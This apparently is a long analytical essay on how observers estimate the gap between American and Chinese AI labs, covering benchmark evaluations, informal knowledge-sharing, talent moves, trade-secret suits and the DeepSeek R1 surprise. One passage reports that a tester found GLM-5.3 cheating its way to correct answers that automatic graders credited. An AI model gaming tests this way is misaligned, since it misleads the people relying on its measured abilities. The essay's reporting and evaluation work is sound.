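In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI gave the model's size and the share of its training text that came from each source. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, the company withheld both, along with the model's design, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. That spring the *Washington Post* reported that Google had told its AI researchers to hold back papers until the company had turned the work into products. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was delaying "strategic"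 papers on generative AI by six months. DeepMind still published hundreds of papers a year, so an observer who only counted them would have missed the change.

Safety documents became less dependable too. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing its model card, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the next month without a system card. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that scores developers on how much they disclose, gave an average of 58 out of 100 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The researchers changed some questions and added companies between the two editions, so the averages are not strictly comparable.

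Chinese labs publish much more of what they build. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable open-weight models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) lists repeated open releases by Z.ai since 2023, although the open version of its GLM-4 model was small and came five months late. Chinese companies also keep some models closed. Alibaba offered its largest model of 2025, Qwen3-Max, only as a service.

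In 2026 the Chinese labs became slightly more guarded. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. It later released them under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

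A two-week wait makes little difference to a foreign observer when estimates of China's lag differ by months. Longer delays would matter more, and so would a lab's decision that its best model was too dangerous to release at all.

### CAISI's evaluations

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its duties include evaluating "adversary" systems and the state of international competition, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

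The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published its first evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025, comparing three from DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The largest gaps were in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best, V3.1. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed that "American AI dominates". That claim fits some tests better than others. V3.1 nearly matched GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, which covers general knowledge (89.0% to 89.8%), but scored far lower on Cybench, a set of hacking problems (40.0% to 73.5%).

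Those figures come from CAISI's next evaluation, of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, in December 2025. CAISI called the model the most capable from China at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 56.2% of the software problems in SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 54.8% for V3.1 and 66.7% for Anthropic's Opus 4, then six months old.

In May 2026 CAISI (2026) published an estimate in months. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released some eight months earlier. To get there it had to combine scores from benchmarks of very different difficulty, and it borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

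probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI's software then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On its published scale, 400 extra points of ability multiply a model's odds of solving any task by ten. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 makes its odds about 14 times as high. On a task where V4 has a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 should have about 93%. On an easy task where V4 succeeds 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach 99.6%, less than five percentage points higher.

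The same difference in ability can therefore produce a large or tiny difference in scores, depending on how hard the questions are. This is a problem for claims such as the one in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that the best Chinese models were only about 3% behind. A 3% difference in scores might mean a lag of a few weeks on a hard test or a year on an easy one.

### How the choice of benchmarks changes the answer

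DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 roughly matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which would put it only two months behind. CAISI's scores show how both estimates could come from honest tests of the same model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
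| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |

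On the last six benchmarks, V4 averages 87.8% and Opus 4.6 averages 87.2%, so a developer that reported only those could truthfully say its model was level with Opus 4.6. On the first three, which DeepSeek's report did not include, V4 averages 40.7% and Opus 4.6 averages 56.3%.

Training on public benchmark questions may explain some of the difference, since CAISI keeps PortBench private and few outsiders have seen the ARC-AGI-2 questions it used. But V4 also did badly on the hacking benchmark, which is public, so such training can't explain all of it. The mathematics tests are too easy to separate the best models.

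CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made V4 look weak. But the result also depends on how it weighted them. CAISI counts five fields equally, including hacking and abstract reasoning. If only the nine benchmarks in the table count, the three on which V4 did worst carry half the total weight. If all nine were weighted equally, those three would carry a third, and V4 would look closer to the American models. CAISI also had to estimate V4's hacking score from a subset of the tasks. Its published margin of error, 28 points either way, covers chance variation in the results but not the choice of tests.

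Some of the agency's findings favour Chinese models, even though its job includes promoting American dominance. In 2025 it found that an American model could match DeepSeek's best for 35% less, but in 2026 it reported that V4 was cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. When it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics questions, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower.

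Z.ai had said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8. CAISI judged the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, but agreed with Z.ai that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding.

### Hacking tests and the latest Chinese models

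The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested the same models on hacking alone. It gave each one five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten attempts at attacking a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched the four-month-old Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, but got only as far through the network as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old.

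| Chinese model | Basis of the estimate | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own results | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, all fields | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all fields | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, network attack | Just under 7 months |

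UK AISI concluded that the gap had narrowed, from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, described CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap. Both could be right, because CAISI's chart shows ability, and the same lag in months means a bigger difference in ability when the leaders improve faster. UK AISI also tested only hacking, and warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

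Moonshot's Kimi K3 produced the widest disagreement. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that in July it tied GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking of Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said K3 had overturned the conventional view that China was six to eight months behind. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz put the lag at four months or more, most likely six, and thought K3 probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use.

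The British and American institutes tested K3 together and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model's launch. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, and the way it hosted the model limited the tests the institutes could run. K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The leading American models scored 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models reached step 28.5.

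These results are compatible with the Arena ranking because Arena voters mostly reward helpful, well-written answers, and hardly any of them ask for a browser exploit. A company choosing a chatbot could reasonably rely on the votes, but a government worried about cyberattacks should give more weight to the exploit test.

Comparisons between models can vary widely by test, even within one field. According to eWeek, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, just ahead of the 83.8% it listed for Anthropic's Mythos 5, but 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. A model can pass a CyberGym task by triggering a known flaw, which is much easier than building a complete attack. The headline that GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos 5 was therefore accurate only for CyberGym.

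Because Z.ai released the weights, several organizations could check its claims. CAISI published its assessment in September. Anthropic ran its own tests, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found that the model could build complete exploits unaided (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026), an ability Anthropic had first announced in Mythos Preview five months earlier. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about a free competitor, but Japan's AI Safety Institute, which has no such interest, found in October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超*, 2026).

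Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the testing company Irregular found GLM-5.3 had reached some correct answers by cheating. An automatic marker gives full credit for such answers, so testers have to read the record of what the model did. Test set-ups can also make scores too low. UK AISI thought it had slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24.4% in the joint report two weeks later, though the model's weights had not changed.

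By late November the estimates still differed. Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as export controls and the crackdown on distillation took effect.

### Speed and the cost of reading

Companies used to absorb one another's published research slowly. Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006), in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, measured how long American companies took to cite each other's work. The most common lag was 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for technology, measured by patents. These figures overstate how long companies took to learn of each other's work, because a researcher may read a paper years before publishing the work that cites it.

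AI researchers now post preprints, which anyone can read before journal review. Within days of DeepSeek's R1 paper, a group at Berkeley reproduced a small version of its main result for about $30 in computing. The main delay now comes before publication, while a lab decides whether to release the work.

Government tests of released models take a little longer. CAISI published its results on Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after the model's release. It dated its GLM-5.2 report 22 days after release, but the report includes a share valuation from nine days after that date, so it must have come out at least 31 days after release. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four weeks after that.

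Running the tests is cheap. UK AISI estimated that one full attempt at the network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' prices. Building the simulated network and paying experts to interpret the results costs far more.

Keeping up with published research takes more work as the number of papers grows. The preprint server arXiv announced in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. Its moderators were seeing more thin papers, and arXiv limited each person to two papers a month from 1 October as a stopgap response to AI. Submissions still rose to 42,152 that month, then a record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

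Most of those papers have nothing to do with rival labs, so somebody has to find the ones that do. At two minutes each, reading all 42,152 abstracts from October would take about 1,400 hours, a month of full-time work for nearly nine people. An AI system can do the first sorting for much less. Specialists would still have to repeat the most important experiments, since nobody can tell from an abstract whether a method works at the scale of a leading lab.

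## Informal contact: conversation, job moves and unofficial dialogues

A researcher who can't tell from a paper whether a method works at scale can sometimes ask someone who has tried it. Many people at rival labs have studied or worked together, and they talk at conferences, parties and job interviews. Most of these conversations are legal and cost almost nothing. They stay private, unlike a leak to a reporter, and neither person is a recruited spy.

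### Why engineers help their competitors

An engineer may answer a competitor's question out of friendship, to build a reputation as an expert, or because they might want a job there one day. They may also expect help in return, which Eric von Hippel, an economist at MIT, found to be the main reason in the best-known study of the subject. *Cooperation Between Rivals* (von Hippel 1988, first published in 1987) covers American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces instead of making steel from ore. Von Hippel picked the four largest producers and six others at random, out of about 40, and interviewed managers, mostly by telephone, about what know-how their firms had developed, whom they shared it with and what they held back.

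All ten firms routinely traded know-how they considered proprietary, sometimes with direct competitors. Some trained a competitor's workers for free or sent staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment. The firms kept no accounts of these trades but expected a fair return. A manager at Bayou Steel told von Hippel, "How much is exchanged depends on what the other guy knows." Von Hippel added an eleventh firm, Quanex, because others had described it as an exception. Quanex did not trade know-how and said it had nothing to learn from the minimills, though some of the minimills disputed that claim.

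The managers were describing their own behaviour, and von Hippel had no way to check how much they shared. Ten firms in one industry also can't show how common the practice is elsewhere. In less systematic interviews, he and his students found that trading was apparently widespread among aerospace firms but rare or absent among makers of powdered-metal parts.

### When trading pays

Von Hippel explains the pattern with a model. Let R be what a firm earns from a piece of know-how if its trading partner has it too, and let ΔR be the extra the firm earns if the partner doesn't. Suppose two firms each have one piece that the other lacks, and both pieces have the same R and ΔR. The table shows what each possible outcome is worth to one firm, with made-up numbers for a minor fix (R = 3, ΔR = 1) and for a breakthrough (R = 3, ΔR = 5).

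| Outcome for the firm | Value | Minor fix | Breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms share | 2R | 6 | 6 |
| Neither shares | R + ΔR | 4 | 8 |
| It receives but doesn't share | 2R + ΔR | 7 | 11 |
| It shares but receives nothing | R | 3 | 3 |

Both firms do better by sharing than by keeping their secrets if R is greater than ΔR, and worse if ΔR is greater than R. When sharing pays off, each firm could gain even more by taking information without giving any, but other engineers will soon stop sharing with an engineer who does that.

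Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they shared most know-how freely until a competition for an important government contract approached. They then stopped sharing anything that might affect who won, and started again after the award. Exclusive know-how was worth more before the deadline because competitors had no time to work it out independently.

Engineers sometimes misjudge what a secret is worth. One minimill earned an extra $140 per ton because it alone could roll a particular shape, in an industry where a typical product cost about $284 per ton to make. The firm kept the method to itself for several years, until its production staff apparently explained it to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

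If the model also applies to AI labs, an engineer would tell a friend at another lab how to fix a fault that keeps crashing training runs, since the friend could probably solve it in a week or two anyway. The engineer would not mention a new training method that gives their lab a lead of several months. Rivals would then learn little through informal contact about the techniques they most want, and least just before a major release. They may learn more about capabilities, because an employee who would never explain a method may still hint that the next model is very good.

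Labs also have a reason to tell competitors about safety problems. Von Hippel gives the example of chemical companies telling one another about the hazards of dioxin. An accident at one AI lab could bring regulation on all of them, so each benefits when the others avoid accidents.

### What a lab's private information is worth

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control. In spring 2026, in *How useful is the information you get*, he estimated how much he was missing by not working at an AI company. He imagined choosing between a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with its private information, and a crystal ball that would tell him now everything he would otherwise know *n* months later. His median guess was that the two would be equally useful for helping AI go well if *n* were 2.5, and the company staff he asked gave a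 similar median.

Shlegeris is an outsider who talks to researchers at leading labs all the time. Those he knows through safety work usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, but others occasionally volunteer what seem to be important company secrets. His 2.5-month lag therefore already takes into account what he hears informally. Someone who relied on published sources would presumably be further behind, though he doesn't estimate how much.

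He thinks the most useful private information concerns safety work, such as how companies train a model's character and what goes wrong when they do. He ranks early knowledge of capabilities second. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4, the first and longest stage of its training, about seven months before releasing it. By his count, OpenAI also kept o1 secret for ten months, although Reuters had reported on Q* at the start of that period. He believes these delays have shortened because competition pushes companies to release models quickly. Anthropic published test results for Mythos about a month after it began using the model internally, even though it did not plan a general release at the time.

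Shlegeris ranks technical methods last. One exception was the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between making a model larger and training it on more text. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew about them before Google DeepMind published them. But Shlegeris thinks that few such secrets matter for safety and that outsiders can already learn much about how training works from open-weight models.

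Someone who works at one AI company is also still an outsider at the others. Shlegeris often hears the best gossip about one company from friends at another, because some companies closely track rumours about their competitors. Companies also restrict some information internally. He guesses that taking a technical job at a company would close more than half of the gap between what someone like him knows and what its chief executive knows.

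The estimate is Shlegeris's own judgement, and he says he is not very sure of it. One reader of the post pointed out that an employee can run experiments and question the people who ran earlier ones, which teaches more than passively receiving the same information and would make the job worth more than 2.5 months. Another argued that employees can become so confident in their own company's approach that they ignore good work elsewhere, which would make the job worth less. A third agreed that the companies had few technical secrets, but thought open-weight models were further behind than Shlegeris suggested, partly because their developers train on material too close to the test questions.

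The figure also measures how useful the access is for safety. A competitor wants the training methods that Shlegeris ranks last, so it might value the same access much more highly.

He expects the gap to shrink at first, as competition speeds up releases, and then to widen once AI greatly accelerates AI research. A company that is clearly ahead could keep its best models for its own research without fear of losing customers, and there might be little gossip. A delay of the same length would also hide more progress. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, the company now makes about as much progress in 2.5 months as it used to make in five.

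### How rumours go wrong

Someone who hears that a rival has a much stronger internal model usually can't test the claim, so a false rumour may survive for months. Advice about a furnace is easier to check, because an engineer can try it the next day.

Insiders can be wrong about other companies too. OpenAI was secretive about training models to reason step by step, but Shlegeris has heard that it wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about the method. A competitor's employee who asked around at OpenAI might have picked up the same mistaken belief. Insiders can also misjudge their own products. The reaction to ChatGPT in 2022 seems to have surprised even people who had worked on it.

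Rumours are easy to count twice. Two friends at different companies may both report that a rival has abandoned a large training run, when both heard it from the same person at the same dinner. Asking each friend how they know can reveal the shared source, but often they have promised not to say.

A rumour can return to the company where it began. An employee speculates about a competitor over drinks, the listener repeats it as something people at the employee's company believe, and a colleague of the employee later hears it elsewhere and takes it for confirmation. Von Hippel noticed that firms could profitably pass on know-how they had received from others, since buyers cared only whether it was useful. But people who hear a rumour need to know where it came from, because that is the best way to judge whether it is true.

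### Hiring people from a rival

A lab can learn much more from a competitor's employee by hiring them. In the United States, a new employee may use general skills and experience, including those gained at the previous company. They may not bring its files, or reveal or use its trade secrets, even from memory. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that the company has taken reasonable steps to protect. But researchers cannot choose to forget that an expensive experiment failed, and by not proposing it again they can save the new employer money without revealing the result.

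Most of the leading American labs are in California, where state law has made nearly all non-compete agreements void since 1872, so an engineer can leave one lab and join a rival immediately. Since 2024 the state has also refused to enforce such agreements when the employee signed them elsewhere. California courts won't block a move merely because the new job would make it hard to avoid using the former employer's secrets, although courts in some other states may. Britain enforces non-competes that it considers reasonable. *Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some staff there to non-competes of up to a year.

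Those rules affect how current a new employee's knowledge is. Suppose a lab hires one well-informed person from a rival every three months. The latest arrival's knowledge will be 1.5 months old on average, or 13.5 months old if each hire has to wait a year before starting. If progress varies unpredictably by 0.7 months each month, the illustrative figure used earlier, the wait raises the typical error from delay alone from about 0.9 months to about 2.6. General skill lasts longer, so a non-compete hides a lab's current position better than it hides what its people can do.

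Departures can inform rivals even when nobody talks. By June 2026, all 11 of Elon Musk's original co-founders at xAI had left, which competitors could see from public announcements. They could reasonably infer that the company had trouble keeping senior people, but not how good its next model would be.

### xAI's lawsuits over departing staff

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer and one of its first 20 employees. The Deep Dive's *xAI Seeks Emergency Order to Block Ex-Employee From Starting at OpenAI* reported that xAI accused him of copying confidential information about its Grok chatbot days before he resigned to join OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that Li's lawyer accepted that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order, but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself in a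 possible criminal case. Li has denied wrongdoing. He never worked for OpenAI, and xAI's case against him was still active in June 2026.

That September xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that it had recruited staff to get trade secrets. Eight engineers and executives had left xAI in quick succession that summer, nearly all for OpenAI. Courthouse News' *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026) reported that xAI accused one of them of uploading xAI's entire source code to a personal account. It accused another of copying files that included a recording of a meeting at which Musk discussed future plans, products and contracts. If that accusation is true, the recording would have been direct evidence of xAI's intentions, which few of the public espionage cases involve. Two of the eight left for OpenAI but were not accused of taking anything.

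OpenAI answered that it had a right to hire people and that having access to secrets did not amount to misusing them. Its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) noted that xAI never alleged that Li had sent xAI's code to OpenAI. It said the online storage link that xAI found suspicious was a portal for recruitment paperwork. It also pointed out that, by xAI's own account, a second engineer had deleted his copied files before he started at OpenAI.

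Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI revise it. She found that xAI might have a case against a couple of its former employees but had alleged nothing to suggest that OpenAI encouraged the thefts or used what the employees took. The revised complaint relied on a presentation Li allegedly gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed the suit for good on 15 June. According to The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026), she wrote that companies routinely ask candidates about past work, and that a ruling for xAI could expose employers to liability whenever they asked.

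OpenAI had denied that the presentation took place. The ruling did not settle this, because at that stage a judge decides only whether a company's factual claims, if true, would be enough to support its case. The case shows how much a lab may legally ask in an interview, but not what OpenAI learned about Grok.

Even a stronger case might have failed later. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that xAI would eventually have had to prove that OpenAI had used the secrets. That could have been difficult, because outsiders usually can't tell from a model's answers which training method produced them, and another lab may have found the same method independently.

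Apple has made more progress with a similar suit, which concerns consumer devices rather than AI models. It sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees in July 2026. AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026) reports that by October the judge had said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction. It also reports that OpenAI had offered not to use the disputed information while the case continued. OpenAI and the two employees deny the allegations.

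In November OpenAI countersued, alleging that Apple had rehired a man who had spent six months at OpenAI and taken documents about a new device and OpenAI's plans for later ones. Apple denied using him to get confidential information. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Countersues Apple for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2026) also reported OpenAI's statement that 400 people had left Apple to join it. With that many moves, each company will have a fairly good general idea of how the other works, even if everyone who moves follows the law.

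### Contact between American and Chinese researchers

Researchers rarely move between leading American and Chinese labs, but many have ties to both countries. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. These researchers can read Chinese papers and social media in the original, and may know the people who wrote them. At conferences they can also ask a Chinese author whether a method was hard to get working.

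The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met privately with Chinese AI experts in Geneva twice in 2023 to discuss risks. The participants weren't negotiating for their governments, so they could discuss possible limits on AI without committing anyone to them.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are more public. They bring together senior scientists from China, the West and elsewhere, who usually publish a joint statement. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. The Shanghai participants included Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists.

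The Venice meeting produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which called for independent ways to verify developers' safety claims. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the text in Noema, says developers should have to show their own governments that their systems will not cross agreed red lines. The red lines include AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power or deceive its creators. Countries could enforce the rules by closing their markets to developers that broke them.

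An American government could use the statement to learn which limits prominent Chinese scientists were willing to support publicly. Those scientists are unlikely to sign something that Beijing strongly opposes, so their signatures are some evidence that Beijing would at least discuss such limits. The signatures are weak evidence about what DeepSeek or Alibaba will build, because the scientists don't run those companies and might have signed regardless of the companies' plans.

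### Official talks

Officials can make commitments, but they keep closer to prepared positions than people in unofficial dialogues do. The American and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each side learned that the other would state this principle publicly, but neither could inspect the other's command systems.

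In July 2026 the United States and China could both state their positions at a United Nations dialogue on AI governance. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the United States took part at working level. Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty, whereas most non-governmental groups had ranked safety first in consultations before the meeting. Chinese officials could infer from the speech and the speaker's rank that Washington did not regard the UN as the place to negotiate limits on AI. Washington might still accept a private agreement with Beijing, since a government may avoid a large public meeting because it prefers to bargain elsewhere.

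### Checking what the other side says

A promise of restraint is easy to make, so participants have to compare it with later conduct. If a researcher at the Chinese company Z.ai had said privately that it would delay a model that was dangerously good at hacking, a foreign colleague could have trusted her somewhat more after Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026. Z.ai lost some goodwill among developers who wanted the model immediately. But two weeks is a small sacrifice, and it is weak evidence of what the company would do if waiting meant falling behind its competitors.

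Repeated meetings help because participants can see whose earlier statements proved accurate. They can also ask several people the same question separately. Neither check works well on a secret project, since the people they ask may not know about it.

Informal conversations can mislead, even between old friends. In September 1941 the German physicist Werner Heisenberg visited his former mentor Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen. Bohr came away convinced that Germany was working hard on an atomic bomb under Heisenberg's leadership. Heisenberg later said he had hoped that physicists on both sides might agree not to build one. He was one of the best-informed people in Germany, but the conversation left Bohr with an exaggerated idea of the German effort. Only a few months later, the German army gave up on producing a bomb before the war ended. Heisenberg had to speak guardedly in case the Gestapo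 found out, and Bohr had good reason to distrust a visitor from the occupying power.

### Travel limits and suspicion

Governments have made such conversations harder. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Those who still travel are more likely to be people the authorities trust, so what they say may be less candid and less representative. Foreigners can go to China instead, as the IDAIS participants did in 2025, but lab employees who know valuable secrets may need their employer's permission and a laptop with no company data on it.

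American suspicion falls mainly on researchers born in China. In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage in which it also prosecuted academics for failing to disclose Chinese funding. Several of those cases collapsed, including one against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, and the department ended the programme in 2022. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, published by Yu Xie and colleagues in 2023, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The sample was not random, and frightened people may have been more likely to answer, but the concern was clearly widespread.

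The theft cases at American labs give employers a reason to be careful. But a researcher who fears an investigation may stop answering messages from former classmates in Beijing, including harmless questions about published work. The researcher's American lab then loses an easy way to learn which Chinese results other Chinese researchers take seriously.

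## What each channel said about DeepSeek before January 2025

DeepSeek, a lab founded by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer in 2023, released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on benchmarks, and anyone could download it. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, the largest such loss in US history, according to Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025). Meyer's *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (2025) described the administration as being as surprised as investors were. The White House said the National Security Council was looking into the security implications. Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had shaken the consensus that the United States had a strong lead.

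Yet DeepSeek had published many of the relevant facts weeks or months earlier.

### The record before R1

On 6 May 2024 DeepSeek released V2, with open weights and a detailed paper. Its researchers had found a way to compress the working memory a model needs while it writes, which made V2 very cheap to run. The next day Patel and Nishball (2024) wrote in the SemiAnalysis newsletter *OpenAI Is Doomed?* that DeepSeek had not copied Western firms. They estimated that it had trained V2 with a fifth of the computing power used for Meta's Llama 3 70B and a twentieth of that used for GPT-4. A week after the release, Clark (2024) wrote in *Import AI 372* that DeepSeek had a team that deeply understood large-scale training, despite American limits on chip exports.

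In July a publication owned by the Chinese business outlet 36Kr interviewed DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. He said DeepSeek would keep its models open and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an English translation from late 2024, introduced the company as "the Chinese AI lab to watch".

The interviewer also reported that V2 had impressed researchers in Silicon Valley. Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee, had used its training set-up for his own models. But these researchers were reacting to a public paper, and there is no public sign that any of them had heard about DeepSeek's next model from someone at the company. Liang said that nobody on the V2 team had returned to China from abroad, so American researchers probably had few former colleagues there to ask.

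Before releasing its first reasoning model, OpenAI told senior US officials that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, according to Katrina Mulligan, who works on the company's ties with military and intelligence officials (Washington Times, 2025). OpenAI previewed that model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, a little over four months. OpenAI was about right on the timing, but it had not expected a Chinese lab to catch up first.

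DeepSeek put a preview of R1 in its chatbot in November and released V3 on 26 December. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gave the model's size, the chips used and the cost of the training run. It also disclosed, nearly a month before R1's release, that DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on reasoning produced by an R1-series model.

| Date | Channel | Information available | How accurate it proved |
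|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Chinese press | High-Flyer had 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips and wanted to build artificial general intelligence | Right about the aim; the chip count soon went out of date |
| October 2023 | Export rules | The United States banned sales to China of the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed for that market | Consistent with DeepSeek's having bought its H800s legally before the ban |
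| 6 May 2024 | Papers and open weights | V2's design, size and test scores | Accurate, and outsiders could test the model |
| 7–13 May 2024 | Specialist newsletters | DeepSeek was inventive and efficient, and Chinese labs were competitive | Right, eight months early |
| July 2024 | Chinese press | Liang's plans and his complaint about chips | Right about open releases |
| Mid-2024 | Researchers' contacts | Praise for the V2 paper | Right, but added little to the paper |
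| Before 12 September 2024 | Company briefing to US officials | OpenAI was four to six months ahead | Right about the interval; OpenAI did not foresee which lab would catch up |
| Autumn 2024 | US government | Some Pentagon staff were using DeepSeek's chatbot | Shows awareness only; any intelligence assessment remains secret |
| November 2024 | Released models | A preview of R1 | A good early sign, though DeepSeek had not yet released the weights or the method |
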